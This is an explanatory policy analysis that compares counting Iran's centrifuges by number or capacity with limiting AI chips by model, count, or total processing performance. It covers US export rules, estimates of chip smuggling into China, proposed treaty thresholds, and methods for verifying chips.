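Misztal and Ruhe wanted Iran to destroy its advanced machines or ship them out of the country. This would have removed the declared machines from the calculation and avoided the objection that Iran needed spares, since the permitted plant would run only IR-1s. But nobody could have been sure that Iran had declared them all. Inspectors had lost access to monitoring data in February 2021, and in June 2022 Iran had the IAEA remove 27 cameras and other devices. The agency warned that it would face "considerable challenges" in confirming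 the inventory even if Iran handed over every record.

The parties never revived the deal, and Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent soon mattered more than its number of machines. Producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium from 60 percent material takes about 77 SWU if the tails are 5 percent. On paper, 5,060 IR-1s could do that in six days, and a single cascade of IR-6s could do it in a month. By 13 June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent. With that stock in the country, any limit on machines or capacity that still allowed a working plant would have left Iran less than a year from having enough uranium for a weapon.

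### What inspectors can still count

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the United States later joined in, and the attacks lasted until 24 June. Inspectors had last visited the main Natanz plant on 27 May, Fordow on 10 June and the Natanz pilot plant on 11 June. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, satellite images suggested very significant damage at Fordow and extensive damage at the underground Natanz plants, and showed that the above-ground pilot plant was destroyed. The strikes also hit centrifuge workshops in Tehran, Karaj and Isfahan.

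The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025) concluded that the attacks had destroyed or disabled all of the almost 22,000 installed centrifuges. This is probably close to the truth, but it is inferred from the damage to the buildings, because no inspector has been inside. For the first time in more than 15 years, the Institute did not publish a breakout estimate, because it would have had to speculate about how many centrifuges Iran had made but not installed, and whether they still worked.

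Any centrifuges Iran had built but not installed are the largest gap in the count. The IAEA said before the strikes that it could not restore its knowledge of how many centrifuges, rotors and bellows Iran had produced. The pace of installation gives a rough idea of how many machines might be missing. Iran added about 12,500 advanced machines between early 2022 and May 2025, or some 320 a month. If it had three months' worth in reserve when the attacks began, those nearly 1,000 machines would have a capacity of almost 4,000 SWU a year, not far below that of the 5,060 IR-1s the deal allowed. There is no evidence for or against a reserve of that size.

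Iran should also have had up to 11,000 IR-1s left over from before the deal, minus any that had broken. Under the deal, Iran kept these in the second hall at Natanz. It may have moved them after monitoring ended, and the IAEA has reported signs of direct hits on the underground halls there.

By November 2025 Iran had let inspectors back into undamaged sites such as the Bushehr reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. A second round of fighting lasted from February to April 2026. The IAEA stopped its verification work in Iran after 28 February, as the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026) notes. In June the agency could not report the status of Iran's centrifuges or the size and location of its enriched uranium stocks, but it did report that the Karaj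 workshop had been hit again.

Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the most recent IAEA report, from 13 November 2026. Iran has still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. The agency is particularly concerned about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the attacks began. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex that the strikes also targeted. The Institute thought in 2025 that Iran was unlikely to have installed centrifuges there yet.

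As of December 2026, then, inspectors cannot count a single Iranian centrifuge, and the list from May 2025 remains the latest full inventory.

### What a new agreement might limit

The restored UN resolutions already ban Iranian enrichment. A ban doesn't require choosing between a limit on the number of centrifuges and a limit on capacity in separative work units (SWU), because one working cascade of any model would violate it. However, the IAEA cannot verify whether Iran is complying.

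Iran and the United States are exchanging proposals through Qatar. A senior Iranian official said in November that Tehran had sent Washington a proposal, which would be discussed only after the United States met seven demands, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026). The official gave no details. The next day, the Associated Press' *Iran is reviewing proposals focusing on Tehran’s nuclear program, officials say* (2026) reported that Iran was considering proposals from Qatar itself. It is unclear whether any of these proposals would limit the number of centrifuges or their capacity, or end enrichment altogether.

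The public dispute is mostly about uranium. Al-Monitor's *As Trump weighs Iran strikes, possible nuclear opening emerges* (2026) names Iran's highly enriched uranium and inspectors' lack of access as sticking points. Iran's security chief has repeated that the uranium will not leave the country, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In The Jerusalem Post's *Mediators pressing Iran for nuclear program concessions for US peace talks*, a Middle Eastern official involved in the talks said Iran had come close to compromising on its nuclear programme earlier in 2026.

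Dealing with the uranium first makes sense because a single surviving cascade could enrich part of it to weapons grade. If a later agreement allowed some enrichment, inspectors would need a new inventory of centrifuges before they could enforce a limit on either their number or their total capacity. They would have to build it from whatever Iran declared, the wreckage in the bombed halls and the production records of workshops they have not monitored since 2021.

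## Counting AI chips by generation or by total computing power

Governments that want to limit computing power for AI have the same choice of units as the negotiators had with centrifuges. AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. A limit could name particular chips, such as Nvidia's H100, cap the number of AI chips of any kind, or cap their combined speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is one addition or multiplication.

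The choice of measure matters even more for chips than for centrifuges, because chip models differ more widely in performance. An IR-6 centrifuge has about six times the enrichment capacity of an IR-1. Nvidia's B200 chip is about 15 times as fast as its H20, and Nvidia was selling both in early 2025.

Writers on AI agreements have drawn on the Iran deal. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the deal's inspectors counted and numbered items, and sketches a similar system in which states would declare every advanced AI chip's location, specifications and unique identifier. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, warns that the AI equivalent of the deal's one-year breakout time could be hours or even seconds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced chips like enriched uranium. None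 of these works uses the limit of 5,060 centrifuges as a model for limiting chips, so the comparison below has no published source.

### Total processing performance

American export controls rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which counts as two operations and explains the 2 in the formula. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise, but chips process them faster. For the H100:

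16-bit numbers: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824

8-bit numbers: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Halving the bit length doubles the speed, so the TPP barely changes. If a chip's TPP differs between formats, the export rules use the highest value. They exclude the higher speeds that manufacturers advertise for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros.

Regulators can use total processing performance (TPP) as a threshold for a single chip or add it up across many chips. The AI Diffusion rule, which the US Commerce Department issued in January 2025, did both. It gave most countries outside a group of close allies an allocation of 790 million TPP each for 2025 to 2027, with a separate scheme for approved data-centre companies. A country could have used its allocation for about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 B200s. A buyer's orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, did not count towards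 the country's allocation.

This was a capacity ceiling with a built-in rate for exchanging one model for another, which the Iran deal lacked. But it was never tested in practice. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

### What the 50 percent cap counts

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 15 January 2026. Before then, the agency presumed it would refuse licences to export chips like Nvidia's H200 to China and Macau. The rule introduced case-by-case review for chips already on sale in the United States with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read and write data in its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes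 per second. The H200 qualifies for this review, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The B200 exceeds both limits, at 36,000 and 8,000.

The rule also limits quantity, but describes the limit in two ways. Its introduction caps shipments to China and Macau at half of "the total product shipped" to American customers, which suggests a count of chips. The binding clause instead caps the "aggregate TPP" exported at 50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped to American customers "for the same advanced computing commodities".

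So the cap formally measures performance, but for a single model the two versions set the same limit, because every H200 has the same TPP. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, it could export 200,000 under either version.

The wording matters if one application covers several models. Suppose Nvidia had shipped 100,000 H200s and 100,000 A100s, an older chip with a TPP of 4,992. If the agency applied the cap to each model separately, Nvidia could export up to 50,000 of each. If it applied the cap to their combined TPP, Nvidia could export about 65,800 H200s and no A100s. The word "same" suggests separate limits, though the clause could be clearer.

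If each model has its own limit, the cap also excludes chips made mainly for the Chinese market, because a chip with few American buyers would have a limit close to zero, however slow it was. The rule sets no total across models, and each model's limit rises with its American sales. So although the limits are measured in computing power, like a capacity ceiling, they work like a separate count for each model.

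### H100-equivalents

Analysts often convert a mixed group of chips into the number of H100s with the same combined speed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses this unit to estimate how much computing power smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It puts the actual number of chips at about 466,000.

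Smuggling grew much faster in H100-equivalents than in chips:

| Year | Smuggled chips | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

The number of chips rose by two-thirds while their computing power tripled, because smugglers had switched to newer models. As with Iran's centrifuges after 2019, a count of machines would have missed much of the growth in capacity.

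Converting to H100-equivalents also adds uncertainty, because analysts have to estimate the mix of models. Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 is 24 percent higher than one by the Center for a New American Security in number of chips, but 54 percent higher in H100-equivalents. The gap is larger in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers brought in more H100s and H200s and fewer A100s, and an A100 counts as only about a third of an H100.

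H100-equivalents can also depend on the number format. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit by the H100's 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, or a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions give the same ratios for the H20, H100, H200 and B200, but both can differ from TPP ratios for newer chips. Nvidia's B300, for example, is no faster than the B200 with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers but about 50 percent faster with 4-bit ones. A B300 equals about 2.3 H100s by Epoch AI's method, the same as a B200, but about 3.4 by its highest TPP.

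### A thousand chips of each model

The table compares 1,000 chips of each of four models, using Nvidia's published specifications. PFLOP/s means quadrillions of operations per second, and TB/s means trillions of bytes per second.

| Model | Combined 16-bit speed (PFLOP/s) | H100s with the same speed | Combined memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100s with the same bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 150 | 4,000 | 1,194 |
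| H100 | 989 | 1,000 | 3,350 | 1,000 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,000 | 4,800 | 1,433 |
| B200 | 2,250 | 2,275 | 8,000 | 2,388 |

A limit of 1,000 chips of any kind would treat the four rows alike, although the B200s have 15 times the FLOP/s of the H20s. The B200s have only twice the H20s' memory bandwidth. Ranking the chips by bandwidth also changes their order, since the H20 has more bandwidth than the H100 despite being by far the slowest of the four in FLOP/s.

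Estimates of China's computing power depend heavily on whether chips are compared by speed or by memory bandwidth. According to Epoch AI, China legally imported about 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. At 0.15 H100-equivalents each, that is nearly 1.5 million chips. Their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.75 million H100s, about eight times the figure based on speed.

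### Why the right measure depends on the task

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) from memory and perform about two operations per parameter. The slower of these two steps determines how fast the chip can produce text.

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 70 gigabytes. An H100 can read all the parameters 48 times a second, and an H20 can read them 57 times a second. If arithmetic were the only limit, an H100 could generate about 14,100 tokens a second and an H20 about 2,100. For a single user, memory speed is therefore the limit, and the H20 is about 20 percent faster than the H100 despite having 15 percent of its FLOP/s.

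When a chip serves many users at once, it can read the parameters once and use them for everyone. The H20 then reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 users, and the H100 at about 295. With several hundred users, the H100 is nearly seven times as fast. These figures leave out the memory each conversation needs, which would lower all of them. Training also requires a lot of arithmetic each time the chip reads the parameters, so FLOP/s is usually the better guide to training performance.

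Interconnect, the links between chips, matters most when many chips work on one job. In training, chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a small group can generate text almost independently of other chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using this difference to restrict large training runs. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to the outside. They could still serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run, even though their combined FLOP/s would be unchanged.

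American export controls have used performance, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth to decide which chips to restrict, partly because Nvidia designed chips to comply with each new rule. The controls of October 2022 applied only to powerful chips that also had fast interconnect, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower links. A year later the government dropped the interconnect test and tightened the limits on performance. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368 is just below one of the new thresholds, 2,400. When the government restricted the H20 as well, Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered other chips that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth.

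### The limit of 16 H100-equivalents

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would also prohibit groups of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Chips belong to the same group if they are in one place, work together on a job or are connected by fast enough links.

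The limit on chips supports the limits on training just as the limit on centrifuges supported a one-year breakout time. In both cases, the time needed is the total work divided by the rate of work. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues consider the shorter run feasible for someone using undeclared chips and the longer one somewhat impractical.

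The two-year figure depends on the number format as well as the limit. Seven B200s have a combined TPP of 252,000, slightly less than that of 16 H100s. With 4-bit numbers and the same assumption about efficiency, the B200s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about one year. Training a model that way may reduce its quality, but a limit on TPP would still allow it.

The treaty has a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A group that exceeds either limit needs monitoring. The table shows how many chips of each model could stay unmonitored.

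| Model | Allowed by speed | Allowed by memory | Allowed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 106 | 13 | 13 |
| H100 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| B200 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The memory limit is meant to prevent illicit training spread across several small sites. It also closes a large loophole for the H20. Another version of the definitions, *Article II* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, limits only computing speed. It would allow an unmonitored site to have 107 H20s, which together have eight times the memory bandwidth of 16 H100s.

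Scher and colleagues chose speed as the main unit because they consider it the most relevant property of a chip. They set the limit at 16 partly because few individuals own that many H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. They think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000, but might struggle to find groups of fewer than 100.

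### Published specifications

Iran and the United States used different figures for the output of an IR-1 centrifuge, which outsiders could only estimate. A chip's peak speed is much easier to determine, because its maker publishes it and anyone who has the chip can test it. Under the January 2026 export rule, an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before export and confirm their total processing performance (TPP), memory and interconnect bandwidth. The exporter must also explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch, which makes it harder to sell a better chip under an old name.

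Published figures can still leave room for disagreement. The totals in Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases imply that it counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s. That matches Nvidia's specification for the chip in its largest server racks, but Nvidia lists the same model in an ordinary eight-chip server at a speed equal to 2.3 H100s. The faster version exceeds the slower by 11 percent, whereas the American figures for the IR-1 were 36 to 52 percent higher than Iran's.

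A chip's peak speed is comparable to a centrifuge's nominal output, and chips in use rarely reach it. Scher and colleagues describe the 50 percent in their calculation as "realistic but optimistic". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best achievable efficiency for a given job and group of chips as an open research problem. A ceiling on total installed peak speed avoids this problem because both sides can add up published figures without agreeing on how efficiently the chips run.

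### How quickly a list of models goes out of date

The Iran deal named the one centrifuge model allowed to produce enriched uranium, so it automatically excluded any new model. A list of banned chips is weaker because a new chip is legal until someone adds it. Epoch AI estimates that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled into China in 2024 were from the generation of the H100 and H200. In 2025, roughly half were B200s or B300s. A 2024 list that named only the older chips would have missed these newer ones, which had about 70 percent of the computing power smuggled in 2025.

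A list of permitted chips would not have this gap, but it would become more restrictive each year. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip lasts only a few years. Iran could have kept its IR-1s running for a decade with some 12,000 spares, but a data centre limited to one chip model for ten years would probably need replacements long after the manufacturer had stopped making it.

A limit in FLOP/s covers new chip models as soon as they appear. It also avoids some arguments about what counts as an AI chip. Scher and colleagues see no "bright line" between AI chips and other advanced processors, so their treaty would cover any chips that could train or run AI if their combined capacity was high enough. The limit would still need updating. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the size limit immediately for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval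 from the United States and China, the initial members of the treaty's executive council.

### Identifying chips and measuring their use

Inspectors could start counting chips without new technology. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras immediately, as long as governments gave them access. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate on-site inspection as highly effective for establishing where chips are. The inspector would compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the company's inventory and export records.

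Serial numbers can be faked. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly filled a data centre with non-working replica servers, bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace equipment they had already shipped. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking for signs of tampering. A stronger but slower test is to switch on a chip and verify its identity using its built-in cryptographic key.

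Another proposal is to ask owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. This would interrupt few data centres, since they already replace failed chips. In one group of 1,056 A100s and H100s, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

A limit on total computing power requires inspectors to identify each chip's model as well as count the chips. If a company passed off 1,000 B200s as H20s, the chip count would still be correct, but their declared total in FLOP/s would be too low by a factor of 15. As a further check, an appendix to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes calculating how much power the declared types and numbers of chips should draw and comparing it with the data centre's actual use. A large difference could mean the declaration is wrong.

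Establishing what the chips are doing is much harder. Avellar and Grunewald give a low effectiveness rating to comparing a customer's stated purpose with its line of business, and a medium rating to auditing how much computing power cloud companies supply to each customer. Scher and Thiergart conclude that it "appears difficult" to verify that known chips aren't taking part in a large training run. Inspectors could repeat part of the declared work to see whether the results match, but they would need a computer that both sides trusted with secret code and data. Baker and colleagues think monitoring devices in or around chips could eventually provide reliable evidence, but they expect states to be able to evade these devices until research has progressed substantially.

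These difficulties are a reason to limit the hardware a party owns, whichever unit is used to count it. Inspectors in Iran likewise checked the number of installed IR-1s without measuring how much separative work they did. But a hardware limit alone would also restrict harmless uses, such as running existing models for customers. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose therefore allows larger groups of chips if inspectors can monitor their use. If the available methods cannot provide enough assurance about how the chips are used, the owner has to switch them off.

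### What a fixed amount of computing can do

Better algorithms and training data let developers train more capable models with the same chips. Scher and colleagues write that models trained with a given number of operations become rapidly more capable over time. They expect that by the time their treaty took effect, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations would be more capable, perhaps much more capable, than a 2025 model trained with the same number. But in 2025 they thought that recent advances had come mainly from developers using more computing power for training.

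The number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. If it fell to a quarter, a group of chips that once needed two years to train a model of that level would need six months, with no change in their number or combined FLOP/s. Uranium enrichment has no close equivalent to this decline, since enriching natural uranium for one weapon takes about 5,000 SWU whichever centrifuge is used.

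Scher and colleagues try to address algorithmic progress by restricting research on better algorithms and setting their training ban at 10²⁴ operations, below the scale of several 2025 models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. They expect some progress to continue anyway, so officials could lower the thresholds. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on named chip models, total chips or combined FLOP/s would become less restrictive.
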